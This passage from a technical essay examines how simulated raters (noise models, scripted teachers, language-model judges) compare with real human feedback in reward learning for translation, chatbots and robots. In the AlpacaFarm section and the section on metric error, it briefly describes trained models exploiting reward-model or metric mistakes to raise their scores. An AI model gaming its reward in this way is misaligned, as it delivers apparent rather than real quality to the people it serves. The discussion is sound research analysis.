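At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach perfect accuracy. The 18 per cent reversal rate for scores of 0.6 and 0.3 requires β × 0.3 to equal the natural logarithm of 0.82/0.18, so β is about 5. The 38 per cent rate for scores of 0.4 and 0.3 gives almost the same value. For scores on a scale from 0 to 100, the equivalent β is 0.05.

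| True scores | Reversals with fitted noise | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 38% | 48% | 38% |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 18% | 43% | 18% |
| 0.15 and 0.05 | 16% | 48% | 38% |
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 17% | 48% | 38% |
| 1 and 0 | 0% | 27% | 0.7% |

No single β matches the fitted noise near the ends of the scale. For a given β, Bradley-Terry gives a gap of 0.1 the same reversal rate anywhere on the scale, but the crowd workers agreed more closely about very good and very bad translations.

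The problem of units is smaller when the scores come from a reward model that was trained on human choices with the same formula, because its scores are already in units that suit β = 1. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) simulates choices between language-model answers by putting a reward model's scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. That reward model agreed with about 75 per cent of the human choices in two test sets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

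The paper interprets the random choices as those of a pool of raters, arguing that one person would be unlikely to answer the same question differently each time. But when the organisers of WMT had people rank the same translations twice, the raters often contradicted themselves, so the randomness can also represent one inconsistent person.

Researchers also use Bradley-Terry in the other direction, to fit a reward model to choices. The fit estimates how far apart two outputs are from how often the choice between them reverses. If A beats B 82 per cent of the time, their rewards should differ by about 1.5. If a rater never makes a mistake, there are no reversals to estimate from, and moving the rewards further apart always improves the fit. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, therefore treated the scale of their reward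 model as arbitrary. Every 100,000 steps they reset its rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, because training was very sensitive to the scale.

### Mistakes at a fixed rate

Raters also sometimes press the wrong button, even when the answer is obvious. The fitted noise leaves this out, since it gives a translation scoring 0.1 almost no chance of being chosen over one scoring 0.9. An experimenter can add such slips by reversing each choice with a fixed probability.

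A fixed reversal rate is not enough by itself, because it makes choosing between outputs scored 0.4 and 0.3 as easy as choosing between outputs scored 0.9 and 0.1. It also conflicts with Bradley-Terry. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and the rater reverses 10 per cent of all choices. A then beats B at odds of 9 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds. Bradley-Terry multiplies these odds and predicts that A will beat C at 81 to 1, or 98.8 per cent of the time, but the rater picks A only 90 per cent of the time.

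Christiano and colleagues corrected for slips when they fitted their reward model. They assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person had answered at random, and since half of all random answers are right, this amounts to 5 per cent reversals. If Bradley-Terry gives a choice the probability P, the corrected probability is:

0.9P + 0.05

This never falls below 5 per cent, so a single mistake on an easy pair cannot distort the reward model much. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) describes the correction as switching 10 per cent of the labels, but that would produce twice as many errors as the correction assumes. Christiano and colleagues did not add errors to their simulated rater, which always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

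### A simulated teacher with several faults

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a simulated rater, or "teacher", that can combine ties, noise and slips. They used it to test learning methods on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. For each pair of clips, the teacher adds up the true reward in each clip and goes through four steps:

1. **Skip.** If even the better clip's total is below a threshold, discard the pair.
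2. **Tie.** If the totals differ by less than a second threshold, give each clip half a vote.
3. **Noisy choice.** Otherwise, pick a clip with the probability that Bradley-Terry gives, using the constant β.
4. **Mistake.** Reverse that choice with probability ε.

The same steps work for translations, with the true score in place of the total reward. Suppose the skip threshold is 0.2, the tie threshold is 0.05, β is 5 and ε is 0.1. Scores of 0.6 and 0.3 pass the first two steps. The noisy choice is wrong 18 per cent of the time, so the final answer is reversed 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.1, or about 25 per cent, of the time. A harsher teacher could have a higher skip threshold, so severity can affect which pairs get an answer even when it doesn't affect the choices.

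The teacher can also have a short memory, which changes only the third step. The last time step of a clip counts fully, the one before it is multiplied by γ, the one before that by γ², and so on. At γ = 0.9, the last 10 time steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65 per cent of the weight. Short memory has no direct equivalent for sentence-BLEU, which scores a translation only as a whole.

Rewards differ in size between tasks, so Lee and colleagues set both thresholds at 10 per cent of what an average clip currently earns. If the average is 25 points, the teacher skips a pair when both clips earn less than 2.5, and this cutoff rises as the learner improves. But they kept β at 1 for every task, even though its effect also depends on the size of the rewards. If two 50-step clips differ by 0.1 points per step, their totals differ by 5 and the teacher reverses fewer than 1 per cent of such choices.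 With rewards a tenth as large, it would reverse 38 per cent. The amount of noise may therefore have differed considerably between tasks.

Lee and colleagues tested one fault at a time, with ten runs for each condition, on two learning methods that fit a reward model to the choices. Both methods did fairly well when every answer was correct, including when the teacher skipped pairs or declared ties. They often did badly when the teacher could give wrong answers, either through noise at β = 1 or through mistakes at ε = 0.1. (An appendix lists ε as 0 for the mistaken teacher, presumably a misprint, since that teacher would make no mistakes.)

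Wrong answers may do more harm here than noisy ratings did in the 2017 translation experiment because there are fewer answers to average. The translation systems received about 165,000 ratings, while the walking tasks used at most 2,000 comparisons. The reward model uses what it learned from those few comparisons to score much more behaviour, and it will repeat any error it has learned whenever it scores similar behaviour.

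On the harder walking task, which uses a four-legged robot, ties and skips led to better results than perfect labels. Lee and colleagues do not explain why. It may be because a perfect teacher must pick a winner even when two clips are almost equal, which makes their rewards differ too much. A tie correctly keeps the rewards close, and skipping removes pairs in which neither clip shows anything worth learning.

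On the same task, Lee and colleagues compared ways of choosing which pairs to show the teacher. The best methods picked pairs that the reward model was uncertain about. These pairs produced more ties than random ones, but the robot still learned to walk better from them. But a noisy teacher is most likely to prefer the worse option when the two are close in quality.

Lee and colleagues also tried to protect the reward model with label smoothing, which changes the winner's label from 1 to 0.95 and the loser's from 0 to 0.05. It hardly helped with the teacher that made mistakes, perhaps partly because the smoothing allows for 5 per cent of labels being reversed and this teacher reversed 10 per cent.

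### Comparisons and ratings from the same simulated rater

Metz and colleagues simulated six kinds of feedback from the same true rewards, which allows a more direct comparison between choices and ratings. They used ten simulated tasks, mostly walking, running and driving, and created 10,000 pieces of each kind of feedback per task.

| Feedback | What the simulated person provides |
|---|---|
| Rating | A grade from 1 to 10 for a clip |
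| Comparison | The better of two clips |
| Demonstration | A clip of expert behaviour |
| Correction | A better version of a given clip |
| Description | A score for a group of similar moments |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

For the ratings, they divided the range of total rewards into ten bins of equal width. For the comparisons, they dropped pairs whose totals differed by less than 10 per cent of the standard deviation. Noise would reverse these pairs most often, so comparisons may look more reliable in this study than they would in practice.

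The noise changes the underlying reward, and the simulated person chooses based on the changed values. Like the fitted noise above, it reverses choices more often when the two rewards are close. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate human error because it leaves out misclicks and misunderstandings.

They add noise by drawing each rating from a normal distribution centred on the rating the clip deserves and cut off at 1 and 10, with a standard deviation of 10 times the noise level. Unlike the 2017 noise, this noise does not average zero. At a noise level of 0.5, clips that deserve a 10 and a 1 would get average ratings of about 6.6 and 4.4, so the difference shrinks from 9 to about 2. The averages stay in the same order, which may help a learner that standardises its rewards.

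Without noise, most kinds of feedback worked about as well as comparisons. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, but a simulated description is the average true reward of a group of similar moments, which a real person could hardly supply. Recording a demonstration also takes much longer than choosing between two clips, so the same number of answers can take different amounts of effort.

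As the noise grew, the learned rewards matched the true ones less closely. Rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those learned from descriptions. Rewards learned from demonstrations were less accurate to begin with and changed less.

The effect on the trained agents was less consistent. Many still performed well when their reward models were much less accurate, and moderate noise sometimes improved the results, especially for corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise works like label smoothing, by making the reward model rely more on pairs with a clear difference. But each noise level had only three runs, so some of the improvements could be due to chance. Metz and colleagues also contradict themselves about one running task, HalfCheetah, which they describe as sensitive to noise in the main text and as fairly robust in an appendix.

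Even without noise, a reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how well an agent would learn from it. On a task with a simulated human body, agents came close to expert performance although the learned rewards matched the true ones relatively poorly. On a task with a four-legged robot, the match was close, but agents did much worse than the experts. An experimenter therefore has to train an agent and measure its true reward to find out how much harm a simulated rater's errors do.

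## How well results from simulated raters hold with real people

In the 2017 experiment, noise that matched one crowd worker per translation reduced the systems' gain by about a third. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) trained a translation system on real users' ratings, but the ratings did not improve it.

### Star ratings from eBay users

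On eBay's Spanish site, shoppers could hover over a machine-translated product title to see the English original and rate the translation from one to five stars. They left about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Kreutzer and colleagues averaged the ratings of each title and trained a system offline, using only the stored translations and these averages. One method made a stored translation more probable if its rating was above average and less probable if it was below. A second method also used a reward model to estimate ratings for translations that no user had seen.

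The same methods were tried on eBay titles, with undistorted sentence-BLEU as the simulated feedback. The table gives BLEU scores on a test set of product titles.

| Feedback | Stored ratings only | With a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Users' stars | 28.2 | 28.4 |
| Users' stars, shuffled | 28.2 | not tested |
| Sentence-BLEU | 30.2 | 31.1 |
| Sentence-BLEU, shuffled | 28.2 | not tested |

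Shuffling the ratings, so that each translation gets one that belongs to another, removed the gain from sentence-BLEU but did not change the result with users' stars. For this method, the stars were therefore no more useful than random ratings.

The reward model did no better, as its predictions correlated with users' ratings at only 0.12, compared with 0.88 when trained to predict sentence-BLEU. Training against it raised the predicted user rating by 1.5 points out of 100 while BLEU stayed the same, because the reward model overrated translations with serious faults.

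Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that the shoppers' star ratings were too unreliable. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of −0.05 with the shoppers'. One title for bean seeds averaged 1 star from shoppers and 4.66 from the experts. Three other annotators agreed with 42.3 per cent of the 2,000 shopper ratings they checked, mostly the high ones. That figure probably understates agreement across the whole log, because the sample was balanced, while half of all the titles had five stars.

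The experts hardly agreed with each other either (κ = 0.12), so they make a poor standard. But random error does not seem to fully explain the result. As a rough guide, if any one person's rating has a reliability of 0.12, the average of three experts has a reliability of 0.29, and the average of two users, about the number who rated each title, has 0.21. If both groups were judging the same quality, their averages should correlate at √(0.29 × 0.21), or 0.25. The actual correlation on 1,000 titles was −0.05, well below that, which suggests that users were rating something else. Kreutzer and colleagues mention three possibilities, the product, its photograph and the user's satisfaction with the purchase, and they could not rule out malicious ratings.

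The simulated and real experiments also differed in other ways. Shoppers rated translations from eBay's production system, whereas the simulation scored translations from the same system that was being trained. The shoppers' ratings were clustered near the top of the scale, which left little contrast to learn from. The shuffling test shows that the ratings did not help, but it cannot show which of these differences was responsible.

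The system did improve when the researchers ignored the ratings and trained it on the stored translations as if they were correct, which raised BLEU to 34.5. Training on only the five-star translations gave 34.4, and a random selection of the same size gave 34.2, so the benefit came from learning how the production system translated product titles.

Shoppers' searches were somewhat more useful. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded each word of the title that matched the search. BLEU again reached 34.5, and the match between titles and searches rose from 46 to 68 per cent. Training on the same titles without these rewards gave 34.4 and 63 per cent, so the rewards themselves added about 0.1 points to BLEU and about five percentage points to the match.

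### A controlled study with students

If the star ratings failed because they were unreliable, more reliable ratings should work. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested this with university students fluent in German and English. Two systems, one for general text and one adapted to TED talks, each translated the same 400 sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others chose between the two translations of each sentence or declared no preference. Both groups saw some items twice, so the researchers could measure each student's consistency. The table shows Krippendorff's α.

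| | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After standardising each rater | 0.28 | not applicable |
| Most consistent raters only | 0.51 (8 people) | 0.39 (5 people) |
| Without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| One rater, twice (average) | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The last three figures for ratings also use standardised scores, although standardising makes no difference when raters are compared with themselves. Students found choosing slightly easier than rating, but choices were not significantly more consistent.

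A thousand ratings are too few to train a reward model, so Kreutzer and colleagues added 90,000 translations from outside the TED talks, scored with sentence-BLEU. These supplied 80 per cent of the training batches. They then used the reward model to further train a translation system that had scored 27.0 BLEU on TED talks. For comparison, they repeated everything with metric scores in place of the students' feedback.

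| How the system got its rewards | Metric | Students |
|---|---|---|
| The 800 scores, used directly | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| Reward model trained on choices | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| A metric score for every translation it tried | 32.5 | not possible |

The students' ratings were therefore about as useful as the metric's, despite an α of only 0.28. Averaging probably explains much of this. If all sixteen students rated every translation, their average would have a reliability of about 0.86. The eBay titles, by contrast, had about two ratings each, from people who had no instructions. Using only the eight most consistent students' ratings did not improve the translation system further, perhaps because there were fewer ratings to average.

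But the close match between 28.2 and 28.1 is weaker evidence than it looks. Both reward models were trained mostly on the same 90,000 metric scores, and the main results include no reward model trained on those scores alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the students. The first row avoids this problem because it uses only the 800 translations. However, half of those came from a system already adapted to TED talks, and on the eBay data, exposure to such translations alone had helped. A test with shuffled ratings would have shown whether the ratings themselves contributed to the gain.

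The translations were also easier to tell apart than usual, because the researchers had picked pairs with similar lengths and very different metric scores. They measured the final systems only with automatic metrics, so the results would not show whether the students had taught the system something that people value and BLEU ignores.

The system that scored 32.5 could get a score for every translation it tried, computed from a reference translation, whereas the reward models had to generalise from 800 examples. Replacing unlimited scores with a reward model lowered the result by 4.3 points even when the scores came from the metric. Replacing the metric with students lowered it by another 0.1, so little of the drop came from using people. A simulation with unlimited feedback can therefore be far too optimistic even if it imitates individual ratings perfectly.

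### Language models as simulated raters

A simulated rater can also use a language model's choices instead of a metric score. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates raters this way to train chatbots on comparisons between two answers. It has 13 simulated raters, made by giving several language models different prompts. During training, it reverses 25 per cent of the simulated raters' choices to imitate human inconsistency. A thousand simulated choices cost $6, compared with $300 for human ones.

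Without the reversals, the simulated raters agreed with the majority vote of three people 65 per cent of the time, about as often as a fourth person did (66 per cent). These people were unusually careful, because the researchers had kept only the 16 of 34 crowd workers who agreed with them on more than 70 per cent of test questions.

Dubois and colleagues also measured how often one rater disagreed with the majority of three others of the same kind. People disagreed 35 per cent of the time and the simulated pool 26 per cent. Reversing a quarter of the pool's choices raised its disagreement to 43 per cent, making it noisier than real people. A simple model reproduces both simulated figures. If each rater independently gives the pool's usual answer 80 per cent of the time, the disagreement is 26 per cent. Reversing a quarter of the choices lowers the rate of usual answers to 65 per cent and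 raises the disagreement to 43 per cent. In this model, reversing about 11 per cent of choices would have matched the disagreement among people.

Dubois and colleagues tested whether training methods that did well in the simulator also did well with people. They trained models on simulated choices and had simulated raters judge them, then trained models on human choices and had people judge those. The table shows how often judges preferred each model's answers to those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

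| Method | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a policy gradient method | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Generate 1,024 answers, keep the one with the highest reward | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Train on answers picked by the reward model | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Starting model, no feedback | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Train on the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Across all the models tested, the rank correlation between the simulated and human results was 0.98. This includes models such as GPT-4 that the researchers had not trained, which differ so much in quality that almost any judge would rank them correctly. Without these, the correlation across the remaining six models was 0.94. Four of the six had learned from feedback, and their order was the same in both sets of results, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Two other methods did poorly in the simulator, so Dubois and colleagues never tried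 them with people and could not have found out if the simulator was wrong about them.

The sizes of the gains matched less well. PPO improved on the starting model by 10.1 points in simulation and 10.8 with people. But training on answers picked by the reward model gained 5.2 points in simulation and only 1.4 with people, a gain within the margin of error.

Leaving out the variability changed the conclusions. Dubois and colleagues repeated the training with a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with people at least as well as the pool did but was much more consistent, with a disagreement of 10 per cent. With human choices and with the noisy pool, models improved for a while and then got worse as training pushed the reward model's score higher, because they learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes (overoptimisation). This did not appear with the single prompt, so a researcher using it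 would have concluded that training could safely continue much longer. The single prompt also made choosing the best of 1,024 answers look much better than PPO, when PPO was actually better.

In the 2017 experiment, the systems learned directly from the ratings, and noise mainly slowed them down. In *AlpacaFarm*, a reward model learned from 10,000 noisy choices and then scored far more answers than people had seen. Its errors stayed fixed, so the chatbot could exploit them, an effect of noise that the 2017 experiment could not reveal.

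The noisy pool was the most realistic simulator, but training on it produced the worst chatbot. When people judged the results, PPO scored 43 per cent when trained on the noisy pool (slightly below the starting model), 50 per cent when trained on the single GPT-4 prompt, and 55 per cent when trained on human choices. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend the noisy pool for comparing methods and a single consistent judge for training a model that people will use. They tested only simple, single-turn instructions and one small base model, LLaMA 7B, so the rankings may not carry over to today's much more capable systems.

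### Ratings and choices for simulated robots

Robot tasks allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can measure success against the task's own reward function whoever gives the feedback. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review that found fewer than half of the preference-learning methods proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested with people other than their authors.

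Kharyal and colleagues tested their method, R4, with eight people. R4 takes one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by the reward model's scores and adjusts the model until this ranking matches the grades. Seven of them rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, and six rated clips of a one-legged robot hopping. The researchers trained separate reward models on 100 ratings from each person. They made the simulated ratings by dividing the true task reward into bins, without adding noise.

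People behaved quite differently from the simulated rater. They could choose how many grades to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some used a grade only once. They often gave different grades to clips with similar true rewards. Despite this, robot arms trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones. R4 also beat an older rating-based method, whether the ratings were human or simulated. With human ratings, its average final score on the hopping task was 1,410, compared with 724 for the older method.

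Several features of the study made agreement more likely, and a website that pools ratings from thousands of strangers has none of them. The participants read a description of good and bad behaviour before they started, could skip clips they were unsure about, and mostly had a background in computing or AI. The study also trained a separate reward model for each person, which kept one person's harshness from mixing with another's leniency.

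In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) found a larger difference when raters chose between two clips. Their scripted teacher, a simulated rater without noise, added up the true reward in each clip and picked the higher total. It often disagreed with human choices on all the tasks they checked. In one example, the human considered which way a four-legged robot was heading in a maze, but the scripted teacher did not.

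The disagreement affected which methods looked good. On some easier tasks, such as walking and hopping, standard reward models worked better with scripted choices than with human ones. Kim and colleagues' reward model, which considers the whole clip and weights some moments more than others, did well with both. In the maze tasks, robots trained on human choices averaged 20 with a standard reward model and 49 with theirs, compared with 59 for robots trained on the true task reward. Testing only with scripted choices could therefore make the standard models look better than they are.

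The researchers made the human choices themselves, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. But they knew what their model was designed to capture, and other people might have paid less attention to the robot's direction. Either way, adding noise to the scripted teacher would not have corrected it, because the problem was in its underlying score.

### When the metric is wrong about quality

Rounding, noise and severity all change a true score that the experimenter has assumed to be right. Suppose instead that a translation's metric score s is its real quality q plus an error m:

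s = q + m

The error m is fixed for each translation. If the metric undervalues "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital" because the reference says "Violent", it does so every time. Like the repeated errors in Zhu and Kang's answer key, m does not average out. The learner therefore follows the gradient of q + m and can raise its score by finding translations that the metric overrates.

A simulation normally cannot detect this because the experimenter uses the same metric, m, to generate the ratings and to measure progress, so any increase in m counts as an improvement. Measuring progress with a different metric would expose some of the error, but not the part that the two metrics share.

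The size of m depends on the task. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares automatic scores with human ratings of single outputs on five tasks, none of them translation. The table shows Kendall's τ for the best of up to 48 existing metrics, for a language-model judge (Qwen3-32B), and for the paper's own method, which fits a weighted combination of metrics and model judges to a small number of human ratings.

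| Task | Best existing metric | Model judge | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot replies | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Product descriptions | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Code suggestions | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Travel plans | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

A τ of 0.3 means that the metric and people order 65 per cent of pairs the same way, if there are no ties. It corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.45 if the scores are normally distributed. Picking outputs that score one standard deviation higher on the metric would then raise the human rating by only about 0.45 standard deviations on average.

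Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the human ratings. Qwen3-32B is also far from the strongest judge now available. But results differ greatly between tasks, and a metric that works for chatbot replies may be nearly useless for code suggestions.

In translation, newer metrics sometimes give conflicting scores. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) compares the scores that different metrics gave to the same paragraphs. For English–Bengali, CometKiwi and MetricX correlated at 0.82. For English–Bhojpuri, XCOMET and a GPT-4.1 judge were effectively unrelated, with a correlation of −0.01. If two metrics correlate at r, they cannot both correlate with real quality at more than √((1 + r)/2), which is about 0.70 for this pair. At least one must therefore be substantially wrong about Bhojpuri, and a simulation built on it would train a system towards the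 wrong translations, however carefully the experimenter imitated the noise in human ratings.

### Errors that raters share

People can also make the same mistake as each other. Suppose each rater's error on an output has variance σ², and any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ. (Here ρ is not the power used for severity.) The variance of the average error of k raters is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

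(kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) / k² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Only the second term shrinks as k grows. If ρ is zero, the sum is σ²/k, as in the section on disagreement. If ρ is 0.2, a fifth of the variance remains however many people rate the output. The table shows the results for the thunderstorm headline, for which the 2017 noise has a standard deviation of 24.3 on a 100-point scale.

| Raters | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.2 |
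|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 12.9 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 11.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10.9 |

If the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ, the average of k raters is as precise as the average of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent raters. With a correlation of 0.2, an unlimited number of raters is no better than five independent ones.

Researchers have measured this for panels of language-model judges, which increasingly take the place of simulated people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.21, at which no number of similar judges could provide as much evidence as five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a still higher correlation. Its best single judge was more accurate than the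 panel's majority vote, because the weaker judges made the same mistakes as one another and outvoted it.

Using different models as judges makes their errors more independent, but not close to fully so. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their random training seed, and at 0.24 on average between different models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when the judges shared a prompt. On one test set, predictions of a jury's accuracy were typically off by 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent votes, and by 0.8 points when they allowed for the correlation.

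These figures come from models, and people may share fewer errors or different ones. But people do share some preferences that have little to do with quality. In *AlpacaFarm*, both crowd workers and simulated raters preferred longer answers, and picking the best of 16 answers with a reward model raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. When a simulator shares a bias with the people it imitates, a high agreement rate makes it look accurate without revealing the bias.

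Kharyal and colleagues show mathematically what a reward model learns in each case. Let c be a noisy grade for a clip, μ the average grade that the clip would get over many ratings, and R the model's prediction. The expected squared error is:

E[(R − c)²] = (R − μ)² + Var(c)

The model cannot change Var(c), the variance of the grades, so it does best by predicting their mean, μ. Random noise therefore does no lasting harm with enough ratings, as long as better clips still have higher average grades. If raters share a mistake that gives a poor clip a higher average than a good one, the model will learn the wrong order, and more ratings will reinforce the error.

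### When raters change their standards

Besides becoming harsher or more lenient under strain, raters may get tired or expect more as the system improves. The instructions in Kharyal and colleagues' study allowed for this by letting raters add a lower grade, such as −1, if they saw a clip worse than one they had already given the lowest grade. The online version of R4 similarly starts with several grades for poor behaviour and merges them once the robot improves, but the researchers tested that version only with simulated ratings.

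None of these studies measured how much raters' standards changed. The student study comes closest, because the repeated translations appeared in different parts of the task. Students' two ratings of the same translation had an average α of only 0.40, but tiredness, changing standards and ordinary inconsistency would all lower that figure.

The harm from a rater's changing standards depends on how the system learns. Suppose a rater gives every translation 0.1 less in the second half of a task. A system that learns as the ratings arrive can adjust, because its critic will soon predict lower ratings. A reward model trained on the whole log at once will treat later translations as 0.1 worse than equally good earlier ones, unless it takes the date into account. If all the raters raise their standards because the system has improved, their average rating could stay flat while the translations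 get better.
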